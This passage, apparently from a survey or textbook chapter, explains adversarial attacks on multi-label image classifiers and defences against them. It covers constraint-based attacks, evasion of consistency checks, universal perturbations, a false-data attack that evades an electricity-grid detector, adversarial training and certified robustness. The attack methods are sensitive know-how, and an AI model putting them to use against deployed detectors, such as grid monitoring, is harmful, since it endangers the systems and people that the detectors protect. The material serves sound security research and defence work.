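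An attacker may be able to remove either of two labels but not both at once. For example, suppose a toy classifier's input is a single number x, the brightness of a scene. It scores "day" as x and "night" as 1 − x, and outputs each label if its score is at least 0.4. At dusk, x is 0.5 and the classifier outputs both. An attacker who can change x by up to 0.2 can darken the scene to 0.3, which removes "day", or brighten it to 0.7, which removes "night". No change removes both, because x would have to be both below 0.4 and above 0.6. Adding the two successful changes together just returns x to 0.5. Training a separate classifier for each label would not help the attacker, because both classifiers would still receive the same input.

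Yang, Han and Zhang (2021), in *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification*, illustrate the more general case with two straight decision boundaries. When the boundaries are parallel, a change that flips one label can flip the other as well. When they are at right angles, the same change flips only one. If the scores are linear and flipping either label alone takes a change of ℓ2 length d, then flipping both takes

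d / cos(θ/2),

where θ is the angle between the two directions of attack. This is d if the directions agree, 1.41d at right angles, 2d at 120 degrees, and impossible if they are opposite, as with "day" and "night".

The choice of norm also matters. If one label depends only on the left half of an image and another only on the right half, an attacker under an ℓ∞ limit can attack both at full strength, because the limit applies to each pixel value separately. An ℓ2 limit applies to the whole perturbation, so the attacker has to divide it between the two halves.

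**An attack that can remove each of two labels separately may not be able to remove both at once.** Suppose an attack can remove "dog" from 90% of images and, in separate runs, "child" from 90%. The share of images from which a single change removes both could be anything from 0% to 90%. Preserving other labels adds further constraints. If the scores for "dog" and "animal" always rise and fall together, removing both may be easy, while removing "dog" and keeping "animal" may be impossible. Dependence between labels therefore helps an attacker who wants as many errors as possible, but can hinder one who needs a particular set of labels.

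Robustness guarantees for individual labels combine on a single image. If no change within a radius can flip "dog", and none can flip "child", then none can flip either. Averages over a test set only give a range for how often the complete answer is robust. Suppose each of 20 labels is robust on 98% of inputs. If the failures all fall on the same inputs, the complete answer is also robust on 98%. If every failure falls on a different input, 20 × 2% = 40% of inputs have a vulnerable label, which leaves 60% robust. Independent failures would give 67%. The lower limit follows from an inequality in *Multi-label classification* (2020): subset loss is at most the number of labels times Hamming loss.

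Combining certificates that rely on sampling also increases the chance that at least one is wrong. If each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, that chance is up to 2% for 20 certificates. Combined guarantees can also be too cautious. For an image taken at dusk, neither "day" nor "night" can be certified, so a label-by-label analysis has to allow for an attack removing both, even though one always remains. Consistent with this, Jia and colleagues found that single-label certificates extended to sets of labels gave weaker guarantees than a method designed for sets.

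### How many labels can one change flip?

Yang and colleagues measure a classifier's "attackability" by the largest number of decisions that one change can make wrong:

C\*(x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of the number of labels j with h_j(x + δ) ≠ y_j.

In the dusk example this is 1. Dividing C\* by the number of labels gives the worst-case Hamming loss. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, since any set of labels might be the largest one that can be flipped together, so Yang and colleagues use a greedy search:

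1. Start with an unchanged image and an empty set S.
2. For each label outside S, divide the size of its score, measured from the threshold, by the length of the score's gradient. As in DeepFool, this estimates the distance to the decision boundary.
3. Add one of the labels with the smallest estimates to S, and run a targeted attack that flips every label in S.
4. Repeat until the change exceeds the budget or S contains every label.

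A more thorough version of the search would try a full attack on every remaining label at each step. Flipping 10 of 20 labels this way would take 164 attacks, compared with 9 for the faster search.

Yang and colleagues prove that a randomised greedy search reaches at least a quarter of the best possible value. That value is the number of labels minus the squared length of the change to the image, so the proof doesn't guarantee a quarter of the labels. The proof also assumes the scores are linear near the image, which is only roughly true of deep networks.

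They also derive an upper bound on the expected worst-case loss. For a linear classifier it has the form

average clean loss on the training data + C · ε + terms that shrink as the training set grows.

C is the larger of 1 and the spectral norm of the weight matrix, the most the matrix can stretch an input. For a deep network, C also multiplies together the norms of all the layers, much like the Lipschitz constants in the previous section. One of the shrinking terms grows with the rank of the weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions the matrix responds to. Yang and colleagues conclude that low-rank classifiers should be harder to attack.

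The bound supports this less well than it seems to, because their bound for clean data contains the same rank term and the attack only adds C · ε. A lower rank therefore narrows the gap between training and test loss with or without an attacker. The bound is also very loose. One of their linear classifiers for spying apps has 16 labels and 483 training apps. If the inputs and the weight matrix both have norm 1, the loss can never exceed 5, but the rank term alone is 6.2 even at the lowest possible rank. The theory can indicate which factors matter, but it can't be used to predict how many labels an attacker could flip.

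The experiments used linear classifiers for spying apps and proteins, and deep networks for VOC 2012 and satellite images. The fast search flipped about as many labels as the thorough one, and sometimes more. Both clearly outperformed three simpler methods. One of these, the obvious extension of single-label attacks, follows the gradient of the total loss. It did badly because it can keep raising the loss on labels that are already wrong instead of flipping new ones.

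Yang and colleagues then trained classifiers with a penalty on the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which favours low rank. This penalty reduced the number of flipped labels more than adversarial training did. The table combines the counts for VOC 2012 in the 2021 paper with clean scores from the 2020 one. F1 combines precision and recall into one number. Micro F1 is calculated over all decisions together, while macro F1 is calculated for each label and then averaged, so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

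| Strength of the penalty | Labels flipped, of 20 | Clean micro-F1 | Clean macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.8 | 0.827 | 0.736 |
| 0.0001 | 10.1 | 0.826 | 0.727 |
| 0.001 | 9.3 | 0.825 | 0.736 |
| 0.01 | 8.5 | 0.819 | 0.709 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.602 | 0.143 |

A moderate penalty protects about two labels with little loss in performance. The strongest penalty protects almost six, but the classifier then fails to recognise most labels, and its output is hard to change because it is nearly the same for every image.

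The 2021 theory is hard to reconcile with the idea that low rank gives robustness. According to the theory, a classifier is easier to attack when its labels' boundaries are aligned, so learning the correlations between labels improves clean accuracy but helps the attacker. A weight matrix of rank 1 makes all the boundaries parallel, which is as aligned as they can be. The nuclear-norm penalty may instead work because it also shrinks the weights, which can make the classifier less responsive to any input.

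Yang and colleagues tested alignment on the spying apps with a different penalty. As the average alignment between labels fell from 0.23 to 0.12, micro-F1 under attack rose from 0.34 to 0.53, and clean micro-F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.70. This agrees with the theory, but the penalty also makes each score less sensitive to the input, so lower alignment may not explain all of the improvement under attack.

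### What carries over

The basic single-label attacks still work. Every label's score has a gradient with respect to the pixels, so an attacker can add up the losses for all the labels and run FGSM or PGD on the total, even if this is a poor way to flip as many labels as possible. Eight of the nine attacks Liu and colleagues tested were adapted from single-label attacks. Gradients can also vanish, because a sigmoid flattens out at extreme scores just as softmax does.

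Norms and budgets need no change, since they only measure and limit the change to the image. But the assumption that a small change to the image does not change the correct answer must now hold for every label, including the label of a background object that covers only a few pixels.

Testing defences against adaptive attacks is just as important for multi-label classifiers. Jia and colleagues cite a defence by Melacci and co-workers that used known relationships between labels to detect adversarial examples. Melacci and co-workers themselves showed that an attacker who took those relationships into account could break it.

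AutoAttack can't be used unchanged because its DLR loss and its targeted runs assume a single correct class. A multi-label version would require deciding which labels the attacker wants to change and which to preserve, and then designing a new loss.

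## Attacks on multi-label classifiers

An attacker can adapt most single-label attacks to multi-label classifiers by changing the loss. Song and colleagues did this in work first presented in 2018, and later studies still use their attacks for comparison. They start from the two sets described in the previous section, A for the labels to change and B for the labels to keep, and turn every label in either set into a constraint. With a threshold of 0.5, removing "dog" while keeping "child" requires a score below 0.5 for "dog" and a score of 0.5 or above for "child".

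### One constraint for each label

ML-CW adapts the attack of Carlini and Wagner. It minimises

‖δ‖ + λ · ( Σ max(0, p_j − 0.5) + Σ max(0, 0.5 − p_j) ),

where the first sum covers the labels that should end up absent and the second those that should end up present. If "dog" scores 0.8 and "child" 0.6, the penalty is 0.3, all of it from "dog". A change that lowers the scores to 0.45 and 0.4 removes that penalty but adds one of 0.1 for "child". The attack tries ten values of λ and keeps the change that meets the most constraints, or the smallest such change if there is a tie.

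ML-DP applies DeepFool's linear approximation to all the constraints together and takes up to 20 steps. But it solves the constraints as equations, so each step moves every label in A and B towards its threshold, even those that only had to stay on the same side. Suppose the score for "dog" is 1 above its threshold and the score for "child" is 3 above, and their gradients have length 1 and are at right angles. A change of length 1 would be enough to remove "dog" without affecting "child". ML-DP instead lowers "dog" by 1 and "child" by 3, which takes a change of length √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.2 and leaves "child" at its threshold, where a slight further change could remove it.

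The two ranking attacks use only the order of the scores. Rank I requires every label that should be absent to score below every label that should be present. Sometimes this is true before the attack. If three labels score 0.01, 0.98 and 0.99 and the attacker wants to remove the second, that label already scores below the third, so the loss is zero and the image doesn't change. Rank II therefore also requires a removed label to score below the labels that were absent from the start (here, below 0.01), and an added label to score above those already present.

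Song and colleagues tested the attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet network that they retrained with a sigmoid for each of the 20 VOC labels. They used 1,000 images for which the network had predicted every label correctly. In the first test, the attacker had to remove one label, add another and leave the other 18 unchanged. In the second, the attacker had to flip all 20 labels. The table gives the share of target labels that did not flip and, in brackets, the root-mean-square change in brightness levels.

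| Attack | 2 labels to flip, VOC 2007 | All 20, VOC 2007 | All 20, VOC 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one sign step | 90.5% (5.9) | 94.3% (9.8) | 94.2% (9.8) |
| ML-DP | 71.5% (11.1) | 91.6% (19.2) | 91.2% (20.5) |
| ML-CW | 5.0% (2.4) | 55.1% (9.2) | 5.2% (10.0) |
| Rank I | 19.0% (3.2) | 84.5% (3.9) | 89.7% (2.9) |
| Rank II | 0.0% (5.2) | 87.6% (6.3) | 90.3% (4.8) |

With two labels to flip, Rank II never failed, but its changes were twice as large as ML-CW's. ML-CW stops soon after a score crosses the threshold, while Rank II pushes it much further. Song and colleagues say that the ranking attacks failed with all 20 labels because they don't use the 0.5 threshold, and that a fixed threshold could be built into Rank II. They attribute ML-DP's large changes to the difficulty of satisfying many linear constraints at once. Treating the constraints as equations probably made this worse.

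They also explain that ML-CW's task gets harder with more labels to flip. That doesn't explain why it left 55% of the labels unflipped on VOC 2007 and only 5% on VOC 2012, since the two networks had the same design and the same 20 labels, and the changes were of similar size.

### Showing every label, or none

A 2024 study by Liu and colleagues helps narrow down the cause. They rebuilt the same network and tried to make it output as many labels as possible. Outputting all 20 labels is almost the same goal as flipping all 20, since the attacked images averaged only about 1.3 labels. They also attacked ML-GCN, a 2019 classifier that learns which labels occur together. The table gives the share of images for which each attack produced every label in the dataset. MI-FGSM is a repeated sign attack with momentum.

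| Classifier | Dataset (labels) | PGD | MI-FGSM | ML-CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues' design | VOC 2007 (20) | 0% | 1.4% | 44.8% |
| Song and colleagues' design | VOC 2012 (20) | 53.3% | 97.3% | 42.2% |
| Song and colleagues' design | COCO (80) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ML-GCN | VOC 2007 (20) | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| ML-GCN | VOC 2012 (20) | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| ML-GCN | COCO (80) | 68.3% | 100% | 99.8% |

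The rebuilt network was again harder to attack when trained on VOC 2007, at least with PGD and MI-FGSM. ML-CW did equally well on both versions when it had to make the network report all 20 labels, but when 17 were enough it succeeded on 66.2% of VOC 2007 images and 96.5% of VOC 2012 images. ML-GCN had no such gap, so the photographs are probably not the cause. The cause may be the network's training loss, which falls when present labels score higher than absent ones but does not use the threshold of 0.5. Two training runs could therefore leave the absent labels at different distances below that threshold. Training the network several times on each dataset would test this.

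On COCO, ML-CW made the rebuilt network output at least 65 labels for every image, but never all 80. Single-step attacks were again weak. Even with a very large budget of ε = 0.3, FGSM made ML-GCN output two labels on only 0.9% of VOC 2007 images. The comparison between PGD and MI-FGSM is less fair, because MI-FGSM took steps five times as long and the results include success rates but not the size of the final change.

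A photograph given 80 labels would look suspicious, so making a classifier output every label is more useful as a stress test than as an attack. Zhou and co-workers (2021) studied the opposite goal, hiding every label. This usually means changing far fewer labels, because few are present in an image. An empty output is also more plausible, since a picture may contain none of the listed objects.

A system that always outputs the top k labels can't give an empty answer, so the attacker has to replace the correct labels with wrong ones. Suppose the correct labels score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the absent ones 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. To remove every correct label from the output when k = 2, the attacker has to make two absent labels outscore the best correct one, which means closing a gap of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. When k = 3, the gap is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In 2021 Shu Hu and co-workers designed a loss for the top-k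 rule and used it for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks, and single changes that work on many images. Later top-k attacks had other goals. For example, a 2023 attack by Sun and co-workers hides a label while leaving the usual accuracy measures almost unchanged.

### Constraints that contradict each other

In 2020 Zhou and co-workers had proposed another way to flip a chosen set of labels. Like ML-DP, their attack uses linear approximations of the scores, but it keeps the constraints as inequalities and looks for the smallest ℓ∞ change by linear programming:

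minimise z subject to −z ≤ δ_i ≤ z for every pixel value i, and to the constraint for each label.

In the earlier example, this attack would lower the score for "dog" without changing the one for "child". *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2024) tested it with a single label to flip and a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels. It succeeded on 56.1% of VOC images with ML-GCN and on less than 20% with two other classifiers, while simpler gradient attacks succeeded on at least 99%. When it succeeded, it flipped only 0.1% of unrelated labels.

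The failures probably occur because the constraints can contradict each other, as when the attacker wants to remove "dog" but keep the closely linked label "animal". The linear programme then has no solution. A gradient attack that only penalises violations can still remove "dog", even if "animal" is lost too. In *Multi-Label Adversarial Attack Based on Label Correlation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues instead use the correlations between labels to keep the change to the input small.

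### Keeping the labels plausible

Related labels also let the defender check whether a classifier's output is consistent. If an attack removes the label "bicycle" but leaves "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle", with no label for another specific vehicle, a program can detect the mismatch and reject the image or send it to a person. To evade this check, an attacker must change the chosen label while keeping the full set of labels consistent.

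Mahmood and Elhamifar (2022), in *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency*, built a check of this kind from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them. They arranged the labels in a tree, with general terms above specific ones, which increased the number of labels from 20 to 35 for VOC and from 80 to 116 for NUS-WIDE, another photo collection. An answer passes if every general label in it appears with at least one label from below it in the tree. The paper also describes the reverse case, a specific label without its general one, such as "bicycle" without "wheeled vehicle", as suspicious, but its formal rule does not cover this.

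Their attack uses the same tree to work out which other labels have to change:

1. Start with the label to remove, such as "bicycle".
2. Go up the tree and also remove each more general label, unless another present label below it still justifies it.
3. Go down the tree and remove the more specific labels in the same way.
4. Run PGD with one loss that flips all the labels on this list and another that keeps the rest fixed.

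If the picture shows only a bicycle and a person, the list is "bicycle", "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle". If it also shows a car, "bicycle" alone is enough, because the other two labels also apply to the car.

The table compares four versions of the attack on ML-GCN with a budget of 0.004, about one brightness level. The attacker had to remove one label.

| Labels attacked | Other labels | Removed, VOC | Removed and passed the check, VOC | Removed and passed the check, NUS-WIDE |
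|---|---|---|---|---|
| chosen label only | free to change | 100% | 28.1% | 4.8% |
| chosen label only | kept fixed | 99.1% | 5.1% | 15.5% |
| chosen and related labels | free to change | 100% | 55.0% | 15.7% |
| chosen and related labels | kept fixed | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |

The four attacks remove the chosen label almost equally often. On VOC, the single-label attack was easier to detect when it kept all the other labels fixed, because the classifier then still predicted "vehicle" but not "bicycle". The full attack did nearly as well on a binary-relevance classifier, where it both removed the label and passed the check on 94.1% of VOC images.

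The near-perfect results depend on the attacker having the same tree as the defender. A check based on other knowledge, such as which objects usually appear together, might still catch the attack. The detection rates cover only attacked images, so they don't measure how often the check would reject an ordinary photograph. It could reject a picture of a vehicle whose specific type isn't on the list.

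### When thousands of labels must stay the same

Adding a loss that keeps other labels fixed works less well as the number of labels grows. Mahmood and Elhamifar found in 2024 that on OpenImages, a very large photo collection with about 9,600 labels, the gradient for changing the target labels and the gradient for keeping the others often pointed in nearly opposite directions. Adding the two losses therefore cancelled much of the attack, and its success rate fell sharply as the number of target labels rose from one to five.

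Their solution is to remove from each step the part that would change the second loss. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the labels to keep, and v the signs of the gradient that flips the target labels. The step follows the direction

v − (g·v / ‖g‖²) · g,

rescaled to fill the budget. Suppose an image has two pixel values, the target gradient is (3, 1) and g is (1, 2). An ordinary sign step of (ε, ε) raises the target loss by 4ε but also changes the other loss by 3ε. The corrected direction is (1, 1) − (3/5)(1, 2) = (0.4, −0.2), which becomes (ε, −0.5ε) after rescaling. This raises the target loss by only 2.5ε but leaves the other loss unchanged, at least to a linear approximation.

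On NUS-WIDE with ML-GCN, at a budget of 0.01, this attack flipped the chosen label and left the predicted labels consistent on 95.8% of images. The attack that ignored other labels succeeded in both respects on 43.5%, and the attack that added a loss to keep them fixed succeeded on 27.4%. On VOC, the attack with the added loss succeeded on 68.9%, compared with 5.1% in the 2022 paper. The larger budget may not fully explain this difference. At any budget, removing "bicycle" while keeping every other label fixed would leave "vehicle" with no specific vehicle to support it, which is inconsistent, so the added loss probably did not keep all the other labels fixed.

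The correction protects the total loss on the other labels rather than each label separately, so one label can disappear if the classifier becomes more certain of others. With one target label on OpenImages, the attack flipped 0.32% of unrelated labels, or about 30 of the 9,600.

### One change for many images

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. Mahmood and Elhamifar (*Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations*, 2025) compute perturbations in advance that remove chosen labels from the classifier's output for any image containing them. Preparing one for every combination of labels is impractical, since 25 labels give over 53,000 combinations of five. They therefore prepare one perturbation per label and add together those for the labels they want to remove.

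Adding together changes that were trained separately doesn't work. On 100 OpenImages labels, with changes limited to 0.05 (about 13 brightness levels), this removed single labels from 97.6% of images, pairs from 29.6% and sets of five from 0.4%. The new method trains each label's change while mixing in random amounts of the others, so that it works when combined with them. It also keeps the changes for different labels at right angles to each other.

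| Labels to remove | Separately trained, then added | Trained to be combined | Trained for that exact set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.6% | 97.3% | 97.6% |
| 2 | 29.6% | 95.8% | 97.9% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 95.2% | 95.7% |
| 10 | 0% | 94.8% | 96.3% |
| 20 | 0% | 95.2% | 96.8% |

The method needs little more training effort for twenty labels than for one, and its results are within about two percentage points of those from training separately for each exact set. Transfer between classifiers was uneven. On NUS-WIDE, changes made on one network removed a single label from 89.9% of images when applied to a second network, but in the other direction the rate was 33.5%, and zero for sets of five labels.

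All these attacks rely on a fixed list of labels with a score for each. A vision-language model that writes its tags as free text has no such list or threshold, so an attacker would have to define a different loss, and the success rates above may not carry over. In 2022, Aich and co-workers used CLIP, itself a vision-language model, to help generate attacks on scenes with several objects when the target model was unknown.

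### False readings in a power grid

Multi-label attacks also work on data other than photographs. In *LESSON*, Tian, Shen and colleagues (2024) attacked a system that looks for falsified meter readings in an electricity grid. The system labels each meter "attacked" or "normal" to show the operator where the false data are.

Grid operators check meter readings for plausibility by estimating the state of the grid, x, from the readings z. They use the relation z = Hx plus noise, where H describes the network, and raise an alarm if the readings don't fit the estimate. Suppose three meters measure x, x and 2x, and x is 5, so they show 5, 5 and 10. Raising only the first reading to 6 creates a mismatch, but raising the three by 1, 1 and 2 gives 6, 6 and 12, which fits a state of 6. An attacker who adds H·c to the readings can therefore shift the estimated state by c without affecting this check.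 The multi-label detector, a neural network, is meant to catch such cases.

To fool the detector as well, Tian and colleagues add a second change of the same form, H·ζ, which also passes the first check. They choose ζ with penalties like those in ML-CW, one for each meter that should appear normal. In the easier versions of the attack, only the meters falsified at first have to appear normal, while in the harder ones every meter does. The attacker may also want to preserve the original error c exactly, and this requirement reduced the success rate more than having to hide every meter.

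The simulations used standard test grids with 14, 30 and 118 buses (connection points), with 500 samples attacked in each setting. When the injected errors were small, every version of the attack succeeded on all samples from the largest grid, and the hardest version succeeded on over 60% of samples from the two smaller grids. Larger injected errors were harder to hide.

These results assume an attacker who knows the grid and the detector's weights and can control additional meters. The second change isn't small in the sense used for images. It may shift each state variable by up to 1 radian, while the small injected errors had a standard deviation of about 0.14. It also falsifies more readings, so "normal" becomes the wrong label for more meters than before.

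## Defences for multi-label classifiers

Researchers have published far more attacks on multi-label classifiers than defences for them. In a list of related work from January 2024, Tian and colleagues cite six studies of attacks and only two defences, one based on domain knowledge and one on randomized smoothing.

While testing attacks, Song and colleagues found a simpler defence. Saving their adversarial examples as JPEG files, which discards fine detail, weakened both ML-CW and Rank II "to some extent". Neither attack took the compression into account. Athalye and colleagues' adaptive attacks reduced accuracy to zero for single-label classifiers defended by cropping, compressing or rebuilding the image, so JPEG compression would probably give little protection against an attacker who expects it.

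### Adversarial training with several labels

Adversarial training needs an attack that makes the loss as large as possible, and with several labels there is more than one loss to choose from. The obvious choice is the sum of the binary cross-entropy losses for the individual labels,

L = −Σⱼ [ yⱼ ln pⱼ + (1 − yⱼ) ln(1 − pⱼ) ],

where yⱼ is 1 if label j is correct and 0 if it isn't.

The loss summed over labels can be a poor guide to the number of errors. Suppose a picture shows a dog and a child. One change lowers the score for "dog" to 0.01 and leaves "child" at 0.9, which gives a loss of 4.71 and one error at a threshold of 0.5. Another lowers both scores to 0.4, which gives a loss of 1.83 but two errors. An attack that maximizes the summed loss would produce the first change, so training against it includes few changes like the second. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, described earlier,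 following the gradient of the total loss was also a bad way to flip many labels. A network trained against a weak attack may resist only that attack, as happened with thermometer encoding.

Jia and colleagues cite *Adversarial Training for Relation Extraction* (Wu, Bamman and Russell, 2017) as an example of multi-label adversarial training. The study used adversarial noise to regularise networks, which means to stop them from fitting the training data too closely, rather than to defend them against attack. The networks read sentences that mention two names and predict how the two are related. Several relations can hold at once, since a person may be both a native and the mayor of a city. The noise made the predicted relations significantly more precise on ordinary text, but this does not show that the networks can resist an attacker.

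The form of the noise also limits how well the method could defend against an attacker. *Denoising Distant Supervision for Relation Extraction* (2018) points out that Wu and co-workers added the noise to sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent sentences, and that the altered embeddings need not correspond to any real sentence. An attacker has to write a real sentence, and the sentences that fool the classifier may have embeddings outside the region that the training covered.

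One search of a preprint archive for multi-label adversarial training found only one paper from 2025 or 2026, Lin, Niu and colleagues' *The Demon is in Ambiguity* (2025). They trained a network to name the activity in a photograph, choosing from 504 verbs. Each training image is labelled with one verb, although a classroom scene may show "teaching", "lecturing" and "writing" together. They therefore had people relabel the 25,200 test images, which raised the average from 1 verb per image to 4.74.

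Lin and colleagues measured mean average precision, which is the area under the precision-recall curve as the classifier's threshold varies, averaged over the labels. Training on PGD examples raised it from 55.1% to 56.6%. Adding a component that links verbs of similar meaning raised it to 55.9% without adversarial training, 57.0% with PGD training, and 56.3% with FGSM training. These figures are for unaltered images, and they report no accuracy under attack.

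Missing labels can also distort the inner attack in their setting. The loss treats every verb except the labelled one as wrong. If a picture shows both teaching and lecturing but is labelled only "teaching", the attack searches for a change that raises the score for "lecturing", and the training step then adjusts the network to lower that score. Average precision still rose, so the distortion can't have done much harm on clean images, but it could matter more for robustness.

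Yang and colleagues' count of flipped labels, described earlier, comes closest to measuring multi-label robustness after adversarial training. Their nuclear-norm penalty did better than adversarial training on this measure.

### Rules between labels

*Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) uses known relationships between labels to recognise attacks. Like the WordNet check described earlier, the system rejects inconsistent sets of labels.

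Networks output scores between 0 and 1, so Melacci and colleagues turn each rule into a formula for how badly the scores violate it. The rule "every cat is an animal" becomes the penalty

p(cat) · (1 − p(animal)),

which is near 1 only if the score for "cat" is high and the score for "animal" is low. A rule with two conditions, such as "whatever flies and lays eggs is a bird", gets a product of three factors: p(flies) · p(lays eggs) · (1 − p(bird)).

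Their introductory example has four labels and four rules. Suppose an ordinary cat picture scores 0.9 for "cat", 0.95 for "animal", 0.02 for "motorbike" and 0.05 for "vehicle". Suppose also that an attacker has altered a motorbike picture so that it scores 0.9 for "cat", 0.1 for "animal", 0.1 for "motorbike" and 0.8 for "vehicle".

| Rule | Penalty | Ordinary cat | Altered motorbike |
|---|---|---|---|
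| a cat is an animal | p(cat) · (1 − p(animal)) | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| a motorbike is a vehicle | p(motorbike) · (1 − p(vehicle)) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| a vehicle is not an animal | p(vehicle) · p(animal) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| at least one label applies | product of (1 − p) over all four labels | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| total | | 0.12 | 0.93 |

The system rejects an image if the total, in which some rules may count more than others, exceeds a threshold. Melacci and colleagues set the threshold so that the system rejected 10% of ordinary validation images, which is a high rate for many applications.

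An "if … then" rule holds automatically when its condition is false, so an attacker could satisfy the first three rules in the table by pushing every score to zero. The last rule prevents this. Melacci and colleagues therefore recommend giving more weight to rules that require some label to be present.

They also add the penalty to the training loss, which lets the network learn from images whose labels are partly or wholly missing. In their experiments, only 30% of the training images had labels, and in two of the three datasets most of the labels on those images were missing too. The rules raised the F1 score of a fine-tuned network on clean images from 98.6% to 99.2% on a set of animal pictures, from 59.3% to 64.0% on CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes added, and from 69.1% to 71.0% on PASCAL-Part, whose labels cover objects and their parts. With complete labels the gain would probably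 be smaller, because the network could already learn from the labels which combinations occur.

Training enforces the rules only on images like those in the training set. The network may break them on other images, and the detector depends on these violations. If a network were built so that its score for "animal" could never fall below its score for "cat", it would seldom break the first rule badly, even under attack, and checking that rule would help little in detecting attacks. Melacci and colleagues call such outputs strongly "paired" and prefer a soft penalty partly for this reason.

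The attack used to test the defence works on two labels at a time. It picks the correct label with the lowest score and the wrong label with the highest, lowers the first score and raises the second, and moves on to other labels once both scores have crossed the threshold by a set margin. This was more effective than attacking all the labels together, which suggests that the summed loss isn't the best choice for the inner attack in adversarial training either. An attacker who knows the rules adds the rule penalty to the objective, so that the attack also favours sets of labels that are consistent with the rules.

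The defence detected adversarial examples well when the attacker didn't know the rules. Melacci and colleagues report that an attacker who does know them can get past it, although this takes a larger change to the image. They leave open how hard it would be for a real attacker to work out the rules.

An attacker could easily work out the rules for everyday objects, such as that cats are animals. Mahmood and Elhamifar took the rules for their attack from WordNet, which is public. Carlini and colleagues say that a defender's secret should be easy to replace, but these rules are not, because nobody can change the fact that motorbikes are vehicles. Rules from a specialised field might be harder to guess. Against an attacker who knows the rules, the only remaining benefit is that the attack needs a larger change to the input, which helps only if the attacker is limited to smaller changes.

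### Certifying how many correct labels remain

MultiGuard (Jia et al., 2022) extends randomized smoothing to sets of labels and comes with a proof of robustness. The underlying classifier outputs a fixed number of labels, k′, for each noisy copy of the image. The probability pᵢ is the share of noisy copies for which the classifier outputs label i. The smoothed classifier outputs the k labels with the highest pᵢ. The numbers k′ and k can differ, for example k′ = 1 and k = 3.

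The certificate guarantees a number of correct labels. If L(x) is the set of correct labels and g(x) the smoothed classifier's answer, the certified intersection size is the largest e for which the method can prove that

|L(x) ∩ g(x + δ)| ≥ e for every δ with an ℓ2 length of at most R.

If a picture shows a beach, a dog and a child, and e is 2, at least two of these labels stay in the answer whatever the attacker does within the radius. The certificate doesn't specify which two, so someone who mainly cares about the dog can't rely on it. If the classifier returns three labels (k = 3), the remaining one may be wrong.

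The proof starts by assuming that an attack succeeds. Suppose k is 3 and the attack leaves fewer than two correct labels in the answer. The answer then contains at least two wrong labels, so the second-strongest wrong label is at least as probable as the second-strongest correct one. If the defender can show that this is impossible within the radius, at least two correct labels must remain. In general, to guarantee at least e correct labels, the e-th strongest correct label must be more probable than the (k − e + 1)-th strongest wrong one.

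The defender therefore needs to know how far an attack can lower the probabilities of correct labels and raise those of wrong ones. For a single label, the Neyman–Pearson argument from ordinary smoothing shows that a change of length R can lower a probability p to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) and raise it to no more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ).

Considering labels together gives a stronger guarantee than considering each one separately. Suppose σ = 0.5 and R = 0.4, and each noisy copy gets one label, as does the final answer. "Dog" and "child" are both correct and each has a probability of 0.45, while the wrong label "boat" has 0.10. An attack could lower either correct label to 0.18 and raise "boat" to 0.32, so neither correct label is guaranteed by itself. But the probability that a noisy copy gets either "dog" or "child" starts at 0.90 and can't fall below 0.68. At least one of the two must therefore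 have a probability of 0.34 or more, which is higher than "boat" can reach, so the answer is always "dog" or "child".

The standard Neyman–Pearson lemma covers this example because each copy gets one label, so "dog or child" is a single yes-or-no outcome. It no longer suffices when each copy gets several labels. If k′ is 2 and "dog" and "child" each appear on 80% of the copies, their probabilities add up to 1.6, which is too large to be a probability. Jia and colleagues proved a version of the lemma for several functions. Their version divides this sum by k′, which here gives 0.8, the share of all output places that these two labels fill. The same bound applies to this share. If R is half of σ, the share can't fall below 0.63, so the two probabilities add up to at least 1.27.

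When k′ and k are both 1 and the image has one correct label, the certificate reduces to that of Cohen and colleagues. The condition becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) > Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + R/σ),

where q is the highest probability that any wrong label can have. In the worst case q is 1 − p, and solving for R gives the familiar radius σΦ⁻¹(p).

Jia and colleagues compared MultiGuard with a single-label method from 2020 that certifies whether one given label stays among the top k. They adapted it by certifying each correct label separately and counting the successes. They tested 500 images from VOC 2007 with 1,000 noisy copies of each, σ = 0.5, one label per copy and three in the answer. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the results were:

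| Method | Certified precision | Certified recall | Certified F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| single-label method, adapted | 24.3% | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| MultiGuard without the joint bounds | 23.6% | 48.8% | 31.8% |
| MultiGuard | 31.3% | 66.4% | 42.6% |

Certified precision is e divided by k, and certified recall is e divided by the number of correct labels, both averaged over the images. The middle row shows that the whole advantage comes from considering labels together. Since each noisy copy got only one label, the standard lemma would have been enough to produce this gain. Jia and colleagues' more general version matters for their tests on MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE, which used three labels per copy and ten labels in the answer.

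Precision is low partly because the classifier always outputs three labels, so precision can't exceed 33% on an image with one correct label. Even so, a precision of 31.3% means the certificate guarantees an average of only 0.94 correct labels per image.

Taking more labels from each noisy copy helps the classifier find more correct labels on clean images, but the guarantee weakens faster as the radius grows. Returning more labels in the final answer raises certified recall but lowers clean precision. More noise has the same effect as in single-label smoothing.

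### Certifying each label against a patch

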